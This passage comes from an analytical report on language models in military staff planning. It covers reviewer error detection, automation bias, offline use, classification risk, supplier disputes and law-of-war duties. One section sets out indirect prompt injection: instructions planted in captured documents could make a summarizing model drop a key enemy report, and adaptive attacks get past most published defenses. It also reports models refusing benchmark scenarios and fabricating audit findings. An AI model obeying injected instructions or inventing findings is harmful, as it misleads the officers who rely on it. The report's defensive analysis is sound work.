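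Results for model-written summaries are less encouraging. In a small randomized trial in *CARE* (2026), three clinicians compared such summaries with the source documents, sometimes with software flagging suspected hallucinations and omissions. All three found more of the real omissions with the flags. Even with them, they removed or rewrote only 56% of the hallucinated sentences. Three readers are too few to establish a reliable rate, but a reviewer who catches 56% of errors would miss at least one in 83% of the 200-item orders above.

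An order drafted from a transcript is like the doctor's note, because the plans officer was in the room and knows what he said. A mission analysis is more like the scientific manuscript, because nobody has a complete record of what it should contain. Models' briefs on MA-Bench also lacked about half of what planners wanted. Officers will therefore probably catch the smallest share of errors in mission analyses, where models leave out the most.

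Time also limits how many errors officers catch. At a minute per item, one officer needs three hours and 20 minutes to check 200 items. If he has only an hour, he can check 60 and catches about 30% of the errors, unless he happens to notice others elsewhere in the draft. Four section officers could divide the draft and finish in 50 minutes.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured how many planted defects AI reviewers caught when they could look up different numbers of lines in the source material. They caught none with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Human reviewers may improve at a different rate, but they also need to open the source to find a number that is plausible but wrong.

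Unneeded drafts waste some of that time. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health workers in New York whose system drafted a reply to every patient message. They used 19.4% of the drafts, and 80% of the messages never got a reply. *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (Patient Care Online, 2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 patient conversations, which found that drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work. A military staff that has a model draft every annex, needed or not, should also expect many unused drafts and others that miss context and may need extra editing.

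### Too much trust, or too little?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether the user is accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Results from doctors' offices may therefore not apply to command posts.

The most direct military evidence comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of 236 West Point cadets. The cadets saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to classify each one as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries, who had taken the same test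 in 2022.

When the AI was wrong on the easier pictures, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences between the groups. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and experience with AI may explain the gap, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% right in practice, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing. The adjustment included practice scores, but it may not have removed the whole effect of skill.

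Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested rather than still in training. Kahn and colleagues count this as good calibration. But the researchers had randomized whether the advice was right, so the description did not predict its accuracy. Officers may respond the same way to a vendor's assurance that its planning tool has passed extensive tests.

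The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials, which would make distrust a far bigger problem than automation bias. That figure is probably inflated. The 236 cadets each did five easier trials, and about 44% of all trials came with AI advice, so roughly 520 of the easier trials should have included it. The paper's total is 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet, who then had no reason to switch.

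But distrust also appears in a larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Simulations by the Australian Army Research Centre, also about lethal force, suggest that people sometimes give an AI's advice no weight.

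These experiments are weak evidence about whether officers will read a draft carefully. A cadet who rejects the AI's answer still has his own, but a logistics officer who rejects a model's annex ten minutes before it is due has nothing to replace it with. The moral weight of a strike may also make people more cautious than they would be with a fuel table, which looks routine even when a battalion's movement depends on it. The cadet experiment also did not test whether people notice what an AI leaves out.

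### When a person makes the result worse

Reviewers can also introduce errors by overruling an AI when it is right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, combined 106 experiments that each tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It measured differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

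People with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The outcome depended heavily on which one that was. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse (g = −0.54). Two tasks from a single study in the collection illustrate the pattern:

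| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the machine. That is a reason to have the engineer officer review the list of implied tasks, and not to let a tired captain overrule a solver's route because another road looks shorter.

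The results have limits for planners because the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before most staffs had language models, and about 85% of the results concern choices from a fixed set of options. On tasks that involved creating something, such as text, people and AI together slightly outperformed the better of the two alone (g = 0.19), but the gain could be due to chance. A staff has to decide in advance which parts of a job to give the person and which to give the AI, but researchers did this in only three experiments. The average gain in those three was also positive but inconclusive.

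### The assistant as a distraction

CAE and Dstl also tested how their language-model assistant for analyzing courses of action affected its users. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025), ten CAE employees with no military service guarded a sensitive site in a simulator, using a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. Each did four ten-minute sessions, with and without the assistant, and with either five or 14 threats.

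The assistant recommended the next step and answered questions. In the busy sessions, participants with the assistant investigated 67% of the threats, compared with 84% without it, a difference of about two threats in 14. They resolved about the same share either way. Eye tracking showed that participants with the assistant spent roughly a fifth of their time reading its window and correspondingly less watching the map, which may explain why they investigated fewer threats.

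Workload scores rose with the assistant, from 39 to 51 in the quiet sessions and from 66 to 71 in the busy ones, though with ten people a difference this size could be chance. Trust in the assistant fell from 70 out of 100 in the quiet sessions to 53 in the busy ones, but people did not question it more. They asked roughly one substantive question per session in both the quiet and busy sessions.

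Most of the assistant's advice seemed credible to Price and colleagues, but it also put the site's main entrance on the north side, where there was water, and wrongly confirmed that extra armed units existed. They did not score the advice for accuracy, so the trial can't show what share of such errors the participants caught.

A test of ten novices using an unpolished interface is weak evidence about trained officers, and the simple threats gave the assistant little chance to help. The models, from the o1 and GPT-4o generation, are also old. But even with newer models, a watch officer will have to read and check a stream of advice, which leaves him less time for the map, and he needs that time most in the busiest hour. A staff writing an order twelve hours ahead has more time to review.

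### Will junior officers lose the skill?

Reviewers can catch errors only in work they understand, and most officers learned to find an implied task by doing mission analysis themselves. Drawing on experience at the Pentagon and the White House, Canter (2026) warns in *Automating the Action Officer* that too much automation would weaken a staff's critical thinking and break the chain of accountability, though he favors automating a good deal of staff work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that automation bias undermines competence because it discourages active reasoning and verification. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a finding that people who received fluent help from a language model felt they understood a subject well but learned the least.

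The usual reply is that officers will spend the time they save on judgment and rehearsal. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says that "in a perfect world" software would handle the minutiae while people thought about strategy and the law. The Fort Polk brigade came fairly close to this. It used the time for war-gaming, and its battalions rehearsed their defense.

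But the section chiefs at Fort Polk had presumably learned to write orders before they had a model, so their success doesn't show how a lieutenant who starts with one would do. The fear and the reply can both be right, because a brigade could plan better this year with models and still have weaker reviewers in five years. No study has followed staff officers long enough to tell.

Better models may not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a new model cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.5%, but officers relax or lose practice and catch 60% of errors instead of 90%. The rate of uncaught errors, p(1 − d), is then 0.002 in both cases, and the chance that a 200-item order contains at least one is still 33%.

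The risk also differs by task. An officer loses little by no longer copying timelines into a matrix. Losing the ability to work out what an order implies is more serious, because an officer who can't do that work can't check it either. The ability to explain a plan is also worth protecting. At an Army workshop described by Modern War Institute, an officer worried about recommending a course of action to his commander without being able to explain why. Junior officers should therefore still do some mission analyses and brief some plans without a model, even when the model is faster.

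### Procedures for review

Lajeunesse and colleagues want a named person to validate each kind of product. This takes little effort and prevents each officer from assuming that another has checked the annex. It works best if the person knows the field and has time set aside. But the person also needs a standard to check against. In *One note in three* (2026), AI reviewers judged suspected errors in medical notes, and changing only the review instruction raised the share they confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. People may be less sensitive to wording, but a captain told to "validate Annex F" still has to guess whether to proofread it or recalculate the fuel.

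Links from each claim to its source make false statements easier to find. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of how people check AI answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources, whereas explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. One experiment with this kind of design, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional model. General warnings that AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects, but descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising. A brigade could list the known kinds of error on a card beside the reviewer's screen.

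Citations cannot reveal an omission, so links should also run from the division's order to the draft. A staff can list every task and restriction in the order and note where the draft deals with each one. Any item with no matching passage is a possible omission.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested a version of this with models checking medical notes. They made pairs of notes that differed by a single error and measured how often a model scored the flawed note lower. It did so 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where guessing gives 50%. Rewording the prompt did not fix this. Having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped, but the two versions of this method still flagged only 25% and 37% of the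 notes with omissions. In military planning, such a list would also leave out any task that the source only implies.

A model can still be useful as an extra reader if the staff gives it small amounts of text at a time. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro found half of the planted errors in single documents but only 2.8% in large batches, where it also reported errors that did not exist, including a "telepathic squirrel". An officer would dismiss the squirrel immediately but could spend twenty minutes checking a made-up conflict between two phase lines.

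A reviewer makes an independent first pass by writing down what he expects before he opens the draft. *Trusting the Tool* summarizes research in which people relied on an AI less when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) found that people who read the task carefully at the start and worked more independently were less influenced by planted misinformation, though they may simply have been more careful in general.

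The evidence is weaker for prompting reviewers to think after they have seen the draft. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some answered what-if questions, some did both and some did neither. The people who looked for assumptions accepted flawed drafts least often, and the researchers recommend that method. But the difference was significant only in comparison with the what-if group, not with the people who got no prompts. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, those who looked for assumptions were less accurate than those without prompts. Participants found doing both exercises the most helpful, although it did not significantly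 improve their accuracy, so a staff should not judge a review procedure by how useful it feels.

A brigade's first pass can be a short list like the engineer officer's list of implied tasks at Aldin. Two officers should write their lists separately, because they will miss the same things if they work together.

Seeding errors in an exercise order would measure d, the share of errors that reviewers catch. Someone outside the staff changes a copy of the order, for instance by swapping two units, moving a time by an hour and deleting the condition that the engineers must clear the bridge. The reviewers then mark up the copy, and the outsider counts the changes they found. The changes need to be plausible, because a test with easy errors would overstate d. Gemini found 75% of the absurd insertions but only 50% of the reversed meanings.

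The number of planted errors also needs to be large. If an officer finds 17 of 20, his true detection rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. To be 95% confident that he catches at least 90% of errors, he would have to find 29 in a row. For at least 99%, he would have to find 299 in a row, more than any single exercise will supply. A division could pool its brigades' results over a year, counting omissions and false statements separately, to learn which kinds of error its staffs miss.

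## What if the network fails or the documents have been tampered with?

A model that drafts good orders in a classroom may be useless or dangerous in the field. In a classroom, the network works, the documents are unclassified and no enemy has tampered with them, and the supplier keeps the service running. If any of these conditions fails, the tasks most affected are those that rely on live data or on documents from outside the headquarters. Writing up an officer's own plan and computing a route are least affected, as long as the software runs on the staff's own machines.

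The brigade at Fort Polk used its tools under favorable conditions, as in the classroom. Its captains wrote for the Modern War Institute that the tools ran in a "benign, connected, unclassified" setting and might not be usable in a classified, contested one.

### Planning without a connection

The largest commercial models run in data centers, so a command post needs a network link to use them. An enemy can jam that link and, if it is a radio link, use the transmissions to locate the command post. The captains compare dependence on a commercial software service to dependence on water or fuel.

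The alternative is a model on the staff's own hardware, where memory is the main limit. A model with N internal numbers, or parameters, each stored in b bits, needs about

N × b ÷ 8 bytes.

A model with 4 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each needs 8 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a good laptop. One with 397 billion needs 794 gigabytes. Compressing each parameter to 4 bits, called quantization, cuts that to about 200 gigabytes, which still requires a server.

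Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, measured how much worse small models are. They gave nine models 136 tactical situations based on real conflicts since 1945 and scored each decision from 0 to 1 on targets, resources, timing and the protection of friendly forces. Three small models ran on a gaming laptop with 16 gigabytes of graphics memory:

| Model | Score at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | Seconds per decision, 16 bits → 4 bits |
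|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 28.5 → 18.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 31.2 → 20.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 26.8 → 17.1 |

The leading commercial models, running online, averaged about 0.8. No staff should ask models as weak as these three for tactical advice.

The test is harder on laptops than it needs to be, though. All three models fit in the laptop's memory without compression, and the same memory could have held a 4-bit model with 20 billion parameters or more. Phi-3 Mini and Llama-3.2-3B also date from 2024. The benchmark's five-second limit, which the small models rarely met, hardly matters to a staff with 16 hours to write an order. The benchmark also doesn't test staff products. Putting a plans officer's transcript into five paragraphs takes less judgment than choosing a target, and a small model might do it well enough. A brigade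 could find out in an afternoon by running an old transcript through a local model and an online one and comparing the errors.

A better substitute is probably a large model whose weights anyone can download, running on a server at the command post. Three such models averaged between about 0.65 and 0.71 in the same test. But Li and colleagues ran them online, so the scores do not show how the models would perform once compressed to fit field hardware. A server also needs power, cooling and someone who can repair it, and the staff has to pack it up whenever the command post moves.

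A broken connection cuts off incoming reports as well as the model, so daily movement summaries, running estimates and agents that search distant databases suffer most. A route solver with a stored map keeps working, but the map won't show that a bridge has since closed. According to Li and colleagues, performance dropped badly when they removed information from the scenarios. A local model can easily summarize yesterday's data as though it were current, so every product should show the time of its last update.

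The staff must still be able to do the core of the work by hand. Suppose 2nd Brigade loses its connection at hour twelve, just after the plans officer has talked through the attack on Aldin. In the remaining four hours the officers cannot write forty pages, but they can produce an overlay, a mission statement, a task for each battalion and a list of times. That may be all the battalions need, and it is easier to send. A 30-kilobyte text takes 100 seconds over a slow radio link of 2,400 bits per second, while a 20-megabyte set of slides takes more than 18 hours. A staff used to long model-written products may not realize this until the network fails.

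The Fort Polk captains advise brigades to assume that the connection will fail, find out which tools still work on a poor one, and rehearse planning without the tools. The rehearsal would be more realistic if someone cut the connection halfway through, leaving half the products on a server that nobody can reach.

### What a prompt reveals

An officer may not put a classified order into an unclassified tool, even to tidy the grammar. The captains warn that careless use could expose classified information this way. A staff can also reveal a plan without pasting any classified text.

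In a hypothetical example, four officers of 2nd Brigade use an unclassified chatbot on Monday afternoon, each making a request that looks harmless. The engineer asks how to estimate the load limit of an old concrete bridge. The logistics officer asks for a timetable for 60 trucks to refuel by 0200 on Wednesday. A planner asks how deep a ford a tank can cross, and the intelligence officer asks how dark it will be at Aldin before dawn on Wednesday. Anyone who can read all four requests will guess that tanks are going to cross the river at Aldin on Wednesday morning.

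US classification rules recognize this problem and call it compilation: facts that are unclassified separately can be classified together if the combination reveals something more. Language models make compilation easy. An officer can have one merge a dozen unclassified reports on roads, fuel and unit locations into a single estimate, and the estimate may be secret although none of the reports is. In general,

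level(draft) ≥ the highest level among its sources.

Software can give the draft the highest marking found in its sources, but only a person who understands the operation can decide whether the draft needs a higher one. By the time that person decides it does, the secret is already on an unclassified system, and deleting the draft may not remove every stored copy.

Who can read the prompts depends on how the model is installed. In the legal dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relies on unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon types into the deployed government version of Claude. On that evidence, Anthropic could not read the questions about Aldin, but an intruder in the Pentagon's network or a colleague with access to the logs could.

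Mission analysis and order writing carry the greatest risk of disclosure because they bring everything about an operation into one place, while questions about doctrine carry the least. Replacing real names with invented ones helps less than officers might expect, since a town with one road bridge and a ford just upstream is easy to find on a map. Doing the whole job on a classified network is safer, and is becoming easier. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that the number of AI vendors cleared for the Pentagon's most highly classified networks rose from one to eight on May 1, 2026.

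Officers on a classified network are not all entitled to see the same files. A search tool that can open every file may include material from a restricted report in a summary for an officer who is not allowed to read that report. The tool should therefore search only the files that the officer using it may read.

### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives an officer's request and the attached documents as one stream of tokens, and it calculates each next word from all of them. Developers train models to obey the user and to treat attached documents as material to read, but nothing in the calculation enforces this distinction. If a captured document contains an instruction to the model, the model may follow it as though the officer had written it.

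Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need access to the staff's computers, because the staff bring in the text themselves, in a captured document, a web page or a message. This differs from Justin Lynch's Thomas Becket problem, in which a machine might act on words not meant as orders, because here the enemy intends the words as orders.

Armies have planted false papers for centuries, and intelligence officers know to doubt a convenient find. A hidden instruction, however, works only on the software. An analyst reading the document would be suspicious of a paragraph addressed to a computer, but an officer who reads only the summary never sees it. At Aldin, such an instruction might make the summary leave out the one report that places the enemy's tank reserve near the bridge. An AI agent could do more damage, since it can also send messages or change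 files.

A determined attacker can often get past existing defenses. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses against prompt injection and similar manipulation. Most of the defenses had stopped nearly every attack in their originally reported tests, but the researchers got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The earlier tests had mostly used fixed attacks, while the researchers adapted theirs to each defense, as an enemy intelligence service would. The defenses are now more than a year old, so the figure is weak evidence about the newest models, but it is a good reason to distrust any resistance rate measured with a fixed list of attacks.

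Even a high resistance rate may not be enough for a tool that reads everything, because small risks add up over many documents. If 50 hostile documents reach a model that resists 99% of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 39%. At 99.9%, it is about 5%. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that attempts are independent. Real attempts would not be, because an enemy who finds wording that works on one headquarters can use it on every headquarters with the same model.

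Summarizing captured material and open sources is the task most exposed to tampering, followed by producing any running estimate that draws on them. Agents that scan incoming reports around the clock, as Agent Network's do, process a great deal of outside text, and people read very little of it. Drafting an order from a transcript is much safer because the text comes from officers in the room.

The most useful precaution is to use one model to read captured documents and another to act on the information. The first model has no tools and can only fill in a form with a unit, a place, a time and a source. Ordinary software rejects anything that does not fit the form. The second model can use tools but receives only the form. An attacker could still get a false location into the form, but could no longer give the second model instructions. The staff should also keep captured documents out of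 any prompt that contains the division's order, and require a person to approve anything an agent sends. Someone should read the original of any report that could change the plan.

### When a supplier drops out

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and by 2026 it was part of the Maven Smart System. In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Department of War began discussing whether to add it to GenAI.mil. According to the district court, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. The Department held that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations.

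On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, the Department would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with any federal agency. The Department might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions.

 

Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The formal designation followed on March 3. Two days later, the Department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

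Hegseth had made the designations under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. On August 27, the district court in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, but noted that the Department may choose any AI vendor. On April 8, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit had denied an emergency request to suspend the other designation (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). It upheld that designation on September 25 by two votes to one. The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude and bar it from defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

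Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to do so because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

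The courts also differed on whether a supplier could sabotage an operation. Emil Michael, the Department's technology chief, had warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during an operation. The district court found no support for this. On the evidence before it, a deployed model is static, and Anthropic cannot access, change or shut it down. The appeals court's majority nevertheless took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The two views are easier to reconcile if the danger comes from restrictions built into a model before delivery, rather than from the company intervening remotely afterward.

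Built-in restrictions sometimes block requests. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the commercial version rather than the government one. In WARBENCH, the three leading commercial models refused between 8% and 18% of the scenarios, including every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict but none set in the former Soviet Union. In MA-Bench, a content filter cut off nine briefs. Before relying on a new model, a staff should test it with a few realistic, unclassified exercise orders to find such gaps.

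Who ends the relationship makes little difference to a planning staff. In this case the Pentagon ended it, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the handover. The 180 days ran out on September 1 with some classified work still running on Claude. On October 5, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using the company's tools, so replacing one supplier took about seven months. Palantir's technology chief says the change did not disrupt operations, according to Belfiore's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (2026), but his company runs Maven, so he has an interest in saying so. No published error counts compare staff work before and after the switch.

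Michael told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. Having eight vendors helps, but less so if all their models reach the staff through the same platform or data center. Kane and Chaudhry report that Pentagon policy calls for adopting frontier models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time for testing.

A change of model most disrupts tasks for which a unit has built its own agents and prompts, like the staff sections' bots at Fort Polk. Wording that kept one model from inventing phase lines may not work on the next. Solvers, order templates and lists of control measures carry over unchanged. A brigade can prepare by keeping its prompts and formats in ordinary files, outside any vendor's product, together with several old transcripts and the orders that officers wrote from them. When a new model arrives, the staff runs the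 transcripts through it and counts the errors. A downloaded model on the brigade's own server also helps, because no supplier can switch it off, though it will slowly fall behind the newest models.

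## What do law and testing rules require of planning tools?

The law of war holds people and states responsible for a plan, whether an officer or a model drafted it, but sets no standard of accuracy for the software. The main American directive on autonomy, as issued in 2023, covers weapons and does not apply to a tool that only drafts orders. A staff therefore has to rely on testing to decide whether such a tool is good enough, but current testing methods support only narrow claims about what a tool does with a particular kind of input.

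### Who answers for a plan

The central rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which includes both staff and commanders.

Suppose a model drafting the target list for Aldin misreads a report and lists a grain store as an ammunition dump. The intelligence officer passes the list on, the operations officer approves it, the commander signs the order, and the artillery destroys the store. In *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, Quéguiner (2006) writes that such decisions have "as many levels of liability as there are links in the chain". Intelligence services are liable for unreliable information. Planners and commanders are liable if they had reliable information and still decided wrongly through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. Quéguiner,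 a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), was writing about human informants and satellites, but his reasoning also applies to models. Nobody can hold a model liable, so the officer who passes on its output is liable for it.

Article 86 sets out a separate rule on command responsibility. A superior is responsible for a subordinate's breach if he knew of it, or had information from which he should have concluded that it was happening or would happen, and did not take feasible steps to prevent or punish it. A model is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, so a commander who signs an order drafted by a model is responsible for it as his own. Article 86 could apply if he knew that his officers were forwarding target lists unread and that unlawful attacks were likely to follow, and let the practice continue.

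A strike can be unlawful without any individual having committed a war crime, because war crimes generally require intent or something close to it, such as recklessness. If three officers each relied a little too much on the previous officer's work, the state may have broken its obligations even though no court would punish any of them. A polished draft from a model makes this more likely, which is another reason to name one person to validate each product, as the Fort Polk captains propose.

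Because Article 57 does not explicitly require a person to do the analysis, some lawyers conclude that software may do it if its analysis is as good as a person's. Even if they are right, someone must decide whether the software is good enough for a particular attack. That person is planning an attack, so Article 57's duties for planners apply to them.

### Which planning products the duty covers

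Most of Article 57 concerns attacks, but its opening paragraph requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. Quéguiner reads this as an obligation in its own right that covers troop movements, maneuvers and withdrawals. A road timetable therefore falls under Article 57 even if nobody plans to fire a shot. The examples below come from the mission at Aldin:

| Duty | Paragraph | Planning product it affects |
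|---|---|---|
| Take constant care to spare civilians | 1 | March routes, fuel points, assembly areas |
| Do everything feasible to verify that targets are military | 2(a)(i) | Intelligence estimate, target list |
| Choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm | 2(a)(ii) | Fire support plan |
| Refrain from attacks with excessive expected civilian harm | 2(a)(iii) | Comparison and approval of courses of action |
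| Cancel or suspend an attack if the facts turn out to be different | 2(b) | Decision points, changes to the order |
| Warn civilians if circumstances permit | 2(c) | Timetable, coordinating instructions |
| Prefer the objective least dangerous to civilians, if the military advantage is similar | 3 | Courses of action |

A route solver that scores roads only on travel time and ambush risk will send 60 fuel trucks through a crowded market if that road scores best. Article 58 requires each side, as far as feasible, to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, which affects where the staff puts assembly area ELM. The solver accounts for neither this duty nor the duty to protect civilians along the route unless an officer enters the market and the town as penalties or closed areas.

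What is "feasible" depends partly on what a force has. Quéguiner explains that armies need not own advanced reconnaissance equipment, but they must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available. This could eventually favor using models. If a brigade has a tool that reliably finds every hospital mentioned in 200 pages of reports, it may be hard to defend not using it. But if nobody has measured the tool's error rate and an officer could have read the reports, relying on the tool would be just as hard to defend.

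Quéguiner notes that the attacker must update the information if hours pass between planning and attack. A speaker at a roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law likewise called the duty continuous, usually lasting until the attack and sometimes through it (IIHL, 2021). A target list that a model compiled on Monday evening therefore needs rechecking before an attack on Wednesday morning.

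The same speaker said that the duty falls on whoever has the authority and practical ability to take precautions. Some states have declared that certain precautions apply only at or above a certain level of command, but the speaker rejected this limit. Models make this disagreement more important, because if a company commander can use one to produce an attack plan in twenty minutes, planning moves down to a level where, on those states' reading, some of the duties may not apply.

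### Treaty and custom

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, including Russia, China, and every NATO member except the United States and Turkey. Israel, Iran and India are also not parties. The United States signed it but never ratified it.

Customary law, the practice that states follow because they consider it law, also binds states outside the treaty. The ICRC's *Precautions in attack* matches the parts of Article 57 to Rules 15 to 21 of the ICRC's study of customary law. The United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions in planning and conducting attacks, but has disputed the study's methods and does not treat every clause of Article 57 as binding. An American and a British officer at the same headquarters may therefore work under slightly different rules. In the case of the grain store at Aldin, both would have had to take feasible steps to check what the building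 was.

### What military policy adds

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions "in weapon systems". Software that drafts a sustainment paragraph is not a weapon system. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the duty of appropriate care falls on commanders and operators who authorize, direct or operate these weapons. Article 57 is broader because it also covers those who plan.

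The directive may have changed since. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The essay argues for treating the software that links sensors, decisions and weapons as a weapon system in its own right. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, which called for tighter definitions. A definition like the one CSIS proposes could cover a tool that ranks targets and passes them to the artillery, but it would probably still exclude one that writes up a plans officer's transcript.

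General principles for military AI apply more broadly because they are not limited to weapons. In 2020 the US Defense Department adopted five, which say its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. These are policy, which the Department can change without Congress, and it is uncertain how much weight they carry in late 2026. NATO agreed six similar principles in 2021, beginning with lawfulness. Britain's Ministry of Defence published its own in 2022 and followed them in 2024 with an internal directive, JSP 936, on how defence teams must develop and use AI. The reliability principle implies that a brigade should test its drafting tool, but none of these principles specifies what counts as a pass, such as how many errors an operation order may contain.

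Article 36 of the Protocol also requires its parties to review the legality of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". A spelling checker for annexes would not count as any of these, but a tool that shapes which targets a force attacks might count as part of a method. Lawyers disagree about where the boundary lies.

### How well do models respect the law?

Li and colleagues scored models on the law as well as tactics in WARBENCH, the benchmark on which small laptop models did badly. Each of the 136 scenarios contains legal traps. In one, the model commands government troops who must reopen a road. Rebels hold the upper floors of a six-story building above the road, beside a maternity hospital that shelters more than 800 wounded people. If the building collapses, it will fall on the hospital.

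Three experts in military law turned the legal principles into checklists. Three language models then applied the checklists to each answer and decided by majority vote. The two scores are

compliance = lawful decisions ÷ opportunities to break a rule,

identification = legal limits correctly mentioned ÷ legal limits that apply.

| Model | Compliance | Identification |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 90.4% |
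| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 75.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 30.2% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 25.4% |

Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations and attacks on protected sites 27%. The large commercial models mostly erred in close cases, while the small ones often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning their legal protection. Compression made this worse, and Llama-3.2-3B's score fell from 31% to 7.5% when Li and colleagues stored its parameters in 4 bits instead of 16. The benchmark did not include compressed versions of the large models, so a brigade that compresses one to run on its own server should test it again on legal limits.

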